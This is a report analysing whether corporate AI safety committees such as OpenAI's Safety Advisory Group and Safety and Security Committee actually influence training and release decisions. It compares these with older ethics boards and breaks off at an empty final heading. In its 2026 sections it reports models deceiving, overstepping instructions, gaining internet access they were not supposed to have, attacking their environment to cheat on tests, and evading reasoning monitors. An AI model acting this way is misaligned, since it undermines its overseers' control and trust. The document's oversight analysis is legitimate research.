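Schuett and colleagues argue that a board is more independent if it chooses its own future members. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, and never because of a member's substantive decisions. The SAG's rules do almost the opposite. Members serve one-year terms, so instead of removing a member whose advice it dislikes, the leadership can decline to reappoint that person a few months later. Reappointment also has a legitimate purpose, since it preserves experience.

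Whether the committee would object at all depends on its information and money. A company may withhold facts, send them late, or hide the important ones in a long document. Schuett and colleagues therefore suggest that a board gather some information itself, for example through trusted employees. The SSC can require reports from OpenAI's leadership, but this helps only if its members know what to ask for and have people to read the answers. Nathan Calvin, a critic of OpenAI and general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about the SSC, particularly if it could hire staff. Meta's Oversight Board had an annual budget of $20 million, and Meta funded it several years in advance through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to use money as leverage over the board.

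Other choices, such as a committee's size or whether it meets in person, don't affect its authority and would matter little if executives disagreed with it. Members' expertise and seniority do matter for an advisory committee, because executives are more likely to listen to people they respect.

A developer must also decide whether a launch can go ahead before the committee has finished its review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee reviews 70% of launches in time and recognises 80% of the dangerous ones it reviews. If launches go ahead unless the committee objects, it stops 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the dangerous ones. If launches need its approval, the 30% it has not reviewed must also wait, so it stops or postpones 86% of the dangerous ones.

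The second rule also delays 30% of the safe launches, and a committee could abuse it by never finishing its review. OpenAI's ban on filibusters avoids these delays, but then a review that is slow or starts too late does not protect anyone.

### What the published scores measure

Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment of governance, and two others reviewed all the scores.

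The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that adopted the best of the 12 companies' provisions on each point would have scored 75%. This gap was larger than for any other part of the frameworks, which suggests that most companies could promise much stronger governance by adopting provisions that others have already written.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 indicators cover five of the companies. Its criteria have the same numbering and nearly the same wording as those of Stelling and colleagues, so the two sets of scores are probably not independent.

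| Company | Governance, Stelling and colleagues | Governance, Future of Life Institute | Advisory committee, Future of Life Institute | Board committee, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 48% | 10% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 90% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 16% | 90% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | not graded | not graded | not graded |
| Meta | 15% | 15% | 25% | 0% |
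| xAI | 16% | 23% | 0% | 0% |

A high governance score is a poor guide to whether a company has a powerful committee. Anthropic has the highest governance score in both sets but does badly on committees. The institute gave it credit for its executive risk officer, a governing body outside the board, and a culture in which employees can speak up. Google DeepMind did very well on its advisory committee and poorly on almost everything else.

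It is also a poor guide to what a committee does. In the institute's weighting, OpenAI's 90% for having a board committee contributes 9 of the 38 points in its governance score. If its documents stayed the same, OpenAI would get those 9 points whether the committee had blocked ten launches or none. Stelling and colleagues gave the SAG 90% as an advisory committee, although its members serve at the leadership's discretion and cannot delay a launch. That grade is reasonable for how clearly the documents describe an advisory role, but not as a measure of the SAG's authority.

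Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they grade documents, not conduct. A company may do more than it publicly promises, or it may break its promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public report on a model's tests, despite committing to share evaluation results.

The grades also involve judgement. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 25% on whether it had assigned responsibility for each risk, while the institute gave it 75%. The raters may have disagreed, or they may have read different versions of xAI's framework. Stelling and colleagues also disclose a possible conflict of interest. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, had helped G42 write its framework, and G42 had the second-highest governance score of the 12.

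### What follows if a company breaks its promises?

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is between OpenAI and the attorney general, who signed on behalf of the people of California. The SSC is not a party. If OpenAI's executives improperly overruled the SSC, enforcement would probably depend on whether the attorney general found out and chose to act. California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so there is little doubt that it is willing to act, but the state would find it harder to learn about a private disagreement than about a public hacking incident.

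The agreements with California and Delaware make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the SSC openly. OpenAI committed to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations, and it must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Abolishing the SSC would presumably count as such a change, but overruling it on a single launch would leave the structure intact and might not require notice to anyone. Calvin told O'Brien that the commitments could be very important if the directors take them seriously, or could "just be the words on paper".

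California's SB 53 applies to other large developers as well. According to Stelling and colleagues, the law requires them to publish a safety framework that also covers the models they use internally, and it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. What counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the law covers, among other things, single incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage, which is over a thousand times the maximum fine for a violation.

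Because the fine depends on a company's own framework, the law may encourage vague promises. A company that promises not to launch any model without its committee's approval risks a fine whenever it makes an exception, while one that says the committee "may" review a launch has promised almost nothing. Many frameworks already leave important decisions to the company's discretion. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

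A company can also cite its committee's judgment to defend itself against a claim that it broke the law, as OpenAI did in an early dispute over SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. A central question was whether OpenAI had correctly applied its own rules on long-range autonomy, meaning a model's ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that proxy tests and "internal expert judgments, including from our Safety Advisory Group" supported its position. Calvin replied that the rules did not look ambiguous to him.

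The SAG's judgement thus became part of OpenAI's defence. Expert judgement is legitimate evidence, particularly since OpenAI says it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy. But the leadership whose decision was in question appoints the SAG's members, and an outsider would need to see their reasoning to know how much weight to give their judgement. If regulators accepted such judgements without examining the reasoning, a committee could protect a company from enforcement without having changed anything.

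The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. The regulator therefore receives more than a company might choose to publish. OpenAI, for example, describes its public document as a summary of its framework for the code. OpenAI also commits to review its framework at least once a year, and to draw up and carry out a remediation plan if the company itself finds that it has not followed the code.

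The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for a board committee and an external auditor, which would fill two of the gaps in many companies' frameworks. For example, seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored 0% on internal audit. But the accord is voluntary, so a signatory that ignored its committee would risk embarrassment but no penalty.

Independent access may matter as much as fines, because nobody can punish a breach that stays secret. In 2025 none of the 12 companies had committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out protocols for the four firms that now work inside the company, including protocols for publication, disputes and discussions with employees. If the firms could also see the SAG's recommendations and the dates of the SSC's briefings,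 they could check whether executives had followed the advice.

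## What happened to the ethics boards and review committees set up before 2024?

Enough is public about a few older committees to compare their advice with what the company then did. Axon dropped at least two products or features after its ethics board objected, and DeepMind changed its plans for releasing AlphaFold after consulting outside experts. The clearest failures came when a company announced something, or allegedly tested it, before its committee had considered it.

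### Google's external council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) lists eight members, including a privacy researcher, a philosopher and a former US deputy secretary of state. Google asked them to discuss hard cases under its AI principles, such as facial recognition, at four meetings over the year. It planned to publish a summary of the discussions but did not promise to follow the council's advice or wait for it before launching a product.

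Google hoped the council would help it avoid press scandals, employee protests and legal trouble, according to MIT Technology Review (2019). Instead, the council caused a press scandal and employee protests. Thousands of employees published an open letter demanding that Google remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew within a week. He did not think the council was the "right forum", Mobile World Live reports.

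Google then ended the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment". The company promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions and kept its internal process for applying the AI principles.

Google dissolved the council in the month it was due to start meeting, so nobody can tell whether the company would have followed its advice. Employees had more influence over Google than the council did. If Google had set up the council mainly to reassure people, the company would have had little reason to keep it once it had the opposite effect. But a company that sincerely wanted advice might also have given up on a group that so many of its staff rejected.

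### Axon's board, from face recognition to armed drones

Axon's ethics board lasted about three years, and its members saw products still in development. They could only advise, and Axon sometimes rejected their advice. But in 2019 Axon announced that it would keep face recognition off its body cameras, as the board had recommended. It also withdrew a software tool for collecting social media data after the board objected, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*.

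The members claim credit for these decisions in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They were leaving in protest, so they had little reason to flatter Axon, but they may have wanted to show that their years on the board had achieved something. Axon might also have decided against face recognition without them.

The board later spent more than a year considering Project ION, a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. Axon proposed a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board commissioned a review of research on whether Tasers reduce the use of force, which found mixed evidence. The Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* describes the safeguards the board worked out, including that the drone should never fire autonomously and that police should need a legislature's permission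 to use it.

In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. The majority acknowledged that Axon was willing to adopt meaningful safeguards, but thought that some police agencies would not enforce them. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also told the company which controls a responsible pilot would need.

Later that month, a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, and AI surveillance to activate them. The board had never evaluated this use. Axon had given the board two days' notice, according to the flyingpenguin blog post *Ethics Shock*, which cites the news site Protocol. The members pleaded with the company to hold back, but they did not have time for a review like the one they had given the police drone.

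Axon had no obvious reason to consult the board so late. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, had proposed drones in schools in a 2019 book (Fortune, 2022), so the company could have asked the board about them at any time in the next three years. Smith defended the announcement by saying the drones could save lives and the public should discuss the idea (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022).

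Nine members of Axon's ethics board announced their resignation on 6 June, and Axon halted the project. The resigning members say the board had twelve people, while Schuett and colleagues say it had eleven.

Smith had said only days earlier that he was pressing ahead, so Axon changed its plans against the known wishes of the executive in charge, which is the strongest kind of evidence of influence. But the board's advice had already failed, and the resignations and the wider public criticism came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Axon also remained interested in drones after the halt. The members who resigned later reported that the company was still promoting weaponised drones at its conference, and by September 2023 it had bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup (2023).

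### DeepMind's committee and the release of AlphaFold

AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. In 2020, DeepMind realised that the system might solve a problem biologists had worked on for 50 years, and had to decide how much of it and its predictions to share. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) is the company's account of that decision.

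DeepMind had an Institutional Review Committee, which met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating membership included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and security and policy specialists. Reviewers could suggest changing or slowing a line of research, or say that a project needed outside advice.

For AlphaFold, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biology, biosecurity and human rights. It had considered leaving out the lowest-confidence predictions. The experts persuaded it to publish them with a confidence score for each part, so that biologists could tell which parts to trust.

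The experts also influenced how freely DeepMind shared AlphaFold. The company was cautious at first because it worried that someone might use the system to cause harm. The discussions convinced it that anyone trying to do so would face many practical barriers, and that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins. Many of the experts argued for free and widespread access. Some also urged DeepMind to support neglected fields, such as research on tropical diseases that mostly affect poor countries.

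The committee then endorsed a plan that followed this advice. DeepMind published its methods and code, formed partnerships with groups working on neglected diseases, and released the predictions in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. By 2022 the database held over 200 million structures. DeepMind said at the time that it knew of no misuse.

This is good evidence that consultation changed a release, because Kavukcuoglu and colleagues describe both the earlier idea and the final plan. It is weaker evidence that the committee changed it. Schuett and colleagues write that the committee played a key role, but in the company's account, outside experts changed the plan and the committee endorsed the result. The committee would deserve more credit if it had prompted the consultation, but Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not say whether it did.

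AlphaFold was also a fairly easy test of the committee. The advice mostly favoured sharing more, so the committee did not have to stop or postpone anything DeepMind wanted to do. The only account comes from DeepMind, but inventing the main facts would have been risky with more than 30 outsiders involved.

### Microsoft's Aether committee and sensitive uses

Microsoft's Aether committee (short for AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research) advises the company's leadership on AI. It is part of a larger system that Microsoft described in a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. An Office of Responsible AI works with designated staff in the product groups, and difficult questions can go to a Responsible AI Council co-chaired by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Smith and Scott can act on the concerns they hear, whereas Axon's board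 depended on a chief executive who could ignore its advice.

Some of Microsoft's reviews concern "sensitive uses", which are roughly applications that could seriously harm people or violate their rights. If these reviews work, we would expect Microsoft to refuse some sales or limit what some customers may do with a product. The company says that working through sensitive uses reinforced the importance of giving customers enough context to use AI responsibly. In that statement, it names no sale or product that the reviews changed.

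Microsoft says that before a limited preview of Bing Chat, a search assistant that ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-4, specialists repeatedly tried to make the system misbehave. The company also reports releasing the product in stages, limiting conversation length so that the model would not drift, and adding filters that could stop harmful answers from reaching the user.

A good review should produce changes like these, but Microsoft listed them without crediting Aether or any other committee. The Bing example therefore cannot show whether Aether was influential or nearly idle.

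### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Microsoft says the companies set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required them. If a model reached a capability threshold the companies had agreed on, it needed a review before its first release or before either company used it in a product. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Several models, including GPT-4, went through this process, and Microsoft reviewed the safety of its own products separately.

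The board seems to have had more authority than Axon's or Google's, since both Microsoft and the board's critics describe it as approving launches. But in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times (in an article republished by the NZ Herald) that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased. Kokotajlo said he had been told that the board had not approved the test. He said the board learned of it from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

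When the article appeared, a Microsoft spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" approved it. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that the board's processes date from 2021. Perhaps the companies had a review process before the board took its later form, but in that case it is unclear who should have approved a test in 2022.

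A second account supports Kokotajlo's. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises part of a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter whose sources included insiders. According to Hagey, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. The two accounts may share sources, so they may not be independent.

Hagey also reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. In 2024 Toner said publicly that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (Fortune, 2024).

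If Hagey is right, the committee did not simply approve whatever it received, although it may not have finished reviewing the other two enhancements. One would have to find out what happened to those two to know whether the committee changed the product. But the directors could not insist that Altman respect the committee's decisions without knowing what they were.

A similar allegation came up in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no. The board she described reviewed new models before release, so it may have been the Deployment Safety Board.

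Murati testified under oath and had worked closely with Altman. She also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive after the directors removed him in 2023 (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026), so she does not seem to have been simply his opponent.

OpenAI answered Kokotajlo and other critics in general terms in 2024. Its spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. In the 2026 trial, the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled anyone about a safety review.

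### Why the same board could succeed and fail

The table compares the five bodies on four points that might explain their influence.

| Body | Authority | Timing of consultation | Access to information | Public resignation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Advice | Ended before it could advise | Google planned to bring it hard cases | Easy for outsiders, and one member left |
| Axon's board | Advice | Over a year for police drones, two days for school drones | Saw products in development | Easy for outsiders, and nine members left |
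| DeepMind's committee | Reviewed projects and endorsed the AlphaFold plan | Before DeepMind had settled the form of the release | Saw projects, papers and collaborations | Probably costly for staff |
| Microsoft's Aether | Advice to leadership | Unclear | Probably good, as an internal body | Probably costly for staff |
| Deployment Safety Board | Apparently approval | Before GPT-4's release in 2023, but allegedly not before the India test | Relied on documents from the companies' staff | Probably costly for staff |

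Formal authority does not explain these results very well. Axon's board could only advise, but the company followed its advice on face recognition. Microsoft apparently needed the Deployment Safety Board's approval for launches, but it allegedly ran a test without asking the board.

Axon is the most useful case for separating the effects of authority and timing, because its board had the same authority in 2019 and 2022. The board had influence when Axon consulted it properly, and almost none when Axon gave it two days' notice. But Smith had wanted drones in schools for years, and he may have consulted the board late because he did not intend to follow its advice. If so, earlier consultation would have made less difference than it seems.

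A committee needs to know about a product to review it, and the people above the committee need to know what it concluded. Axon's board had good access to the police drone but little chance to study the school version. In Hagey's account of OpenAI, the directors heard a false version of the committee's decision.

### Public resignation as leverage

A member of an advisory board who disagrees with the company can threaten to resign and explain why. This threat is more credible from outsiders, who have other jobs and may have joined partly to protect the public. An employee who resigns gives up a salary and could lose shares as well. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he believed this could cost him about $1.7 million in shares, most of his wealth. OpenAI later said that it had never taken back such shares and would drop the clause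 from its standard paperwork.

The public also loses something when board members resign. The Axon members valued their seats because they could see what makers of police technology were planning and warn legislators about it. They lost that access when they left, although they published a report on their deliberations. In late 2022 Axon announced a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products, according to Schuett and colleagues. The resignations may have helped to stop one project, but Axon replaced the board that had opposed it with a body that has a narrower role.

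A threat to resign also works only if the company cares about the publicity. A departure can have little effect on its own, as when Acquisti left Google's council during a much larger protest about another member.

### The cases nobody hears about

These five bodies are not a representative sample. Outsiders know about Axon's drones because nine people resigned publicly, about the alleged events at OpenAI because former insiders spoke out, and about AlphaFold because DeepMind publicized it. A committee would probably attract no attention if it quietly persuaded engineers to fix a product, or if its members kept quiet when executives ignored them.

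The known cases can show that a committee without formal power may influence a product, and that a company may bypass its committee, but not how often either happens. Successes and failures may not become public at the same rate. Suppose 40 of 50 committees work well and 10 fail. If half of the failures become public but only one in 20 successes does, outsiders will hear of five failures and two successes. If companies instead advertise their successes and hide their failures, outsiders will overestimate how often committees work.

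Google's council and Axon's original board no longer exist. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council now does work similar to that of the old review committee, recommending whether a model's development or deployment should go ahead. In 2023, Microsoft still described the Deployment Safety Board as active, and Aether was still advising the company's leadership.

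## Have safety committees changed training or release decisions since 2024?

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, restricted the release of one model and cancelled the release of another, sometimes at considerable cost. But executives and safety staff gave the public explanations for these decisions, and OpenAI's main announcements about Astra, the model at the centre of these events, do not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. The best evidence that a committee changed anything at OpenAI dates from 2024 and concerns procedures rather than a particular model.

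The table uses the five-step ladder to grade the public evidence of each committee's influence. A grade of 1 means the evidence shows only that the committee exists and meets. The committee may still have been decisive in private.

| When | OpenAI's decision | Who explained it | Committee's documented part | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Adopt new safety procedures | The company | The SSC recommended them | 3 |
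| September 2024 | Release o1 | The company | The SSC reviewed the safety assessment | 1 or 2 |
| Summer 2026 | Pause some training for two weeks | Mia Glaese, a vice president | None known | 1 |
| August and September 2026 | Treat Astra as Critical and restrict its release | Glaese and Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | None known, though the framework gives the SAG a role | 1 |
| September 2026 | Pause the most capable models | The company | None known | 1 |
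| September 2026 | Cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Jain | None known | 1 |

### The SSC's first review

After its 90-day review in 2024, the SSC made recommendations in five areas: independent governance, security, transparency, work with outside organisations, and a single framework for model launches. The full board reviewed them, and OpenAI said it was adopting them. Some were concrete. For example, the company was hiring more people for round-the-clock security and had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams. Others were closer to intentions, such as exploring more opportunities for independent testing.

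This is recorded advice that OpenAI says it accepted. It falls short of the fourth step because OpenAI published no earlier plan for comparison, so some of the changes may already have been under way. O'Brien notes that Altman also sat on the SSC until it became independent that year. Recommendations from a committee that included the chief executive are weak evidence of whether it could persuade a chief executive who disagreed.

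The SSC also reviewed the test results for o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI launched that month, and the criteria for deciding whether it was fit to launch. The criteria may matter more, since they determine which results count as a pass. But OpenAI did not report any change to either, or say whether the committee saw them early enough to affect the launch.

A year later, O'Brien asked the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, whether it had ever had to halt or mitigate a release. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. If he would have declined whether or not it had intervened, his refusal is no evidence either way. Executives may speak more frankly to a committee that keeps secrets, but outsiders then can't credit it for decisions it changes. The SSC's undisclosed work could also be broad, since Kolter said its concerns ranged from bioweapons to chatbots'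 effects on mental health.

### Who stopped training in the summer of 2026?

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also stopped research in which models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and allowed each workload to resume only after assessing it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

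OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August but did not answer questions about when it began, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. Help Net Security writes that the pause followed both the attack and early evidence, which OpenAI announced on 7 August, that Astra might have Critical capabilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches 'extensive' review after multiple rogue agent incidents* puts the start in July. If that is right, the pause began before the 7 August announcement, and the attack may have been the only reason for it. Without a confirmed start date, even a dated SAG recommendation would not show whether the advice came before the decision.

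The response took too many resources to be just for show. OpenAI said that the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review interview with Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, reports that he later said OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources away from training. Meyer and Rowan's theory of ceremonial structures would predict a response that took fewer resources. But the resources OpenAI committed are evidence about its intentions, and it could have responded this way even if the SAG and SSC had done nothing.

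Executives took responsibility for both the failure and the remedy. Chen said the accidents had happened on his watch. Glaese told reporters that OpenAI would meet higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. Because executives make the decisions, they would probably say this whether or not a committee had advised them.

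OpenAI also gave staff more power to stop work themselves. When the monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. By November the company had a "Control Room" that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site.

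A committee can't meet within 30 minutes every time an alarm goes off, but it could decide which models the rule covers, how sensitive the alarms should be, or what happens to teams that ignore one. If the SAG helped write the rule, it contributed to every later stop under that rule, but a count of its vetoes would include none of those stops.

Deciding to restart training may be a better test of a safety committee than deciding to stop. After OpenAI's public failure in July, few people would have argued for carrying on as before. By late August, the company had spent weeks on new safeguards, researchers were presumably impatient to resume, and someone had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. In its account, OpenAI attributes all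 of these decisions to "we" without specifying who made them.

### Did the SAG decide that Astra was Critical?

OpenAI announced its decision to treat Astra as potentially Critical one day after reaching that conclusion. Such findings are part of the SAG's job, so the group probably played some part. It may have met that night, or OpenAI's leadership, which does not have to wait for the SAG, may have decided first and told the group afterwards. It is also unclear who prepared the evidence, because OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the team that assessed catastrophic risks still existed.

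The rest of OpenAI's response followed from Astra's designation as a Critical model. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet the new security standards because its 2025 rule requires safeguards for Critical models even during development. Astra was the first model to trigger that rule, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

The SAG might deserve some credit for this even if it said nothing in August, because it oversees the framework. People find it harder to argue with a rule they agreed on before knowing which product it would delay than with a committee that objects at the time of the decision.

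Some of the new controls are tests that don't require a meeting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model acts as its developers intend) that a model must pass before employees can use it as a coding agent. Even after the model passes, its use is restricted for an initial period.

The release decision needed more judgement because the framework's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra's did, and it had some good evidence. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests from testers who were trying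 to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol.

But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. The company's monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra sometimes evaded them when researchers instructed it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings.

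The SAG's written advice would be particularly useful here, because reasonable people could have disagreed about whether to release the model. It could show whether the group had raised the problem with monitoring, whether it thought the safeguards made up for it, and whether it wanted the same restrictions on cybersecurity use.

### Christiano's appointment and the second pause

On 9 September Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and the SSC. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He thought developers could help by strengthening their safeguards, "slowing development as necessary", and sharing evidence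 about risks.

His appointment gave the committee more technical expertise. He has said publicly what he thinks developers should do, so outsiders can hold him to those views and would notice if OpenAI did the opposite and he stayed silent. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, which leaves him free to criticize the company later.

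Within three weeks, OpenAI paused training for a second time and cancelled a release. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. According to IT Home's summary of OpenAI's November account, the company then urgently halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. This incident is a simpler explanation for the pause than Christiano's influence.

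Mint describes the halt more loosely, as coming "amid growing reports" of unpredictable agents. The halt is evidence of working internal controls if OpenAI stopped because its own staff had found a new problem, but less so if it was responding to press coverage of earlier incidents. IT Home's version is more specific and comes from OpenAI's later account, though OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that credits its own staff.

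OpenAI said in September that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it might need to pause again. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would be a natural judge of whether that confidence was justified, but nothing public shows whether anyone asked it.

### The model OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a documented change of plan. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the release would not go ahead. Jain said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

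Tom Duff Gordon, who runs OpenAI's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, later gave British MPs a slightly different explanation. He said the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Both explanations concern the model's behaviour, and neither mentions a committee.

The plan changed for a safety reason, but it is unclear what advice came before the change. Jain's team may have taken the test results straight to the leadership or gone through the SAG.

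It may not be possible to separate these two routes cleanly. The SAG consists of internal safety leaders, so members who advise against a launch would probably do so anyway as part of their jobs. The committee adds something only if it gives them access to executives, a written record, or more weight than they would have individually. For GPT-6.1, the test results seem to have been bad enough that Jain would have been heard without the committee.

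A rough calculation shows why such a clear case is weak evidence of the SAG's influence. Suppose we initially think the SAG is equally likely to have real influence or none. With results this bad, OpenAI might cancel the release 95% of the time if the SAG has influence and 85% of the time if it doesn't. On these invented numbers, learning that OpenAI cancelled the release raises the probability that the SAG has influence from 50% to only 53%. If the results had been borderline, and the chances of cancelling were 60% and 20%, the same news would raise the probability to 75%. Decisions that executives were really unsure about are therefore the most informative, but they are also the least likely to make the news.

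### Outside pressure and other explanations

OpenAI changed how it discloses AI misbehaviour after press coverage, and the sequence of events is clearer than for any of the pauses. In spring 2026, the company's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident, and said it would develop criteria for reporting such cases. On 16 September it published a disclosure framework and six reports on earlier misbehaviour.

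We know what the outside intervention was and what the company did before and after it. There is no comparable public record for either committee, though the SSC could have been pressing for the same framework in private. Under the new rules, OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders determine whether an incident needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Slow disclosure had been a problem. *Media Monitor* reports that, according to the Australian government, OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the country's national healthcare system.

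Political pressure on OpenAI was mixed. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate. But President Trump said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI had little reason to fear that the White House would force it to stop.

State law is a more plausible influence, at least on the Astra decision. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have risked a fine if it had announced the designation and then ignored its own rule for Critical models. The law is a less plausible explanation for the GPT-6.1 decision, because OpenAI gave the model's deception and tendency to overstep as its reasons and cited no legal requirement.

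Reputation probably mattered too. After a summer of incidents, a new model that exceeded its instructions could easily have caused another. Duff Gordon told MPs that the cancellation was "evidence that OpenAI takes safety really seriously". But the company confirmed the news only after a newspaper had reported it, which would be unusual if the aim was publicity. GPT-6 Astra had also been out for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell, and cancelling its successor cost less than cancelling Astra would have.

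The explanation with the most public evidence is that safety staff and executives saw worrying results and acted on them. They have publicly explained their reasons under their own names, and OpenAI has published many of the tests. But this evidence also comes from the company, and it covers only cases where people were worried enough to stop.

### An appeal to the committees

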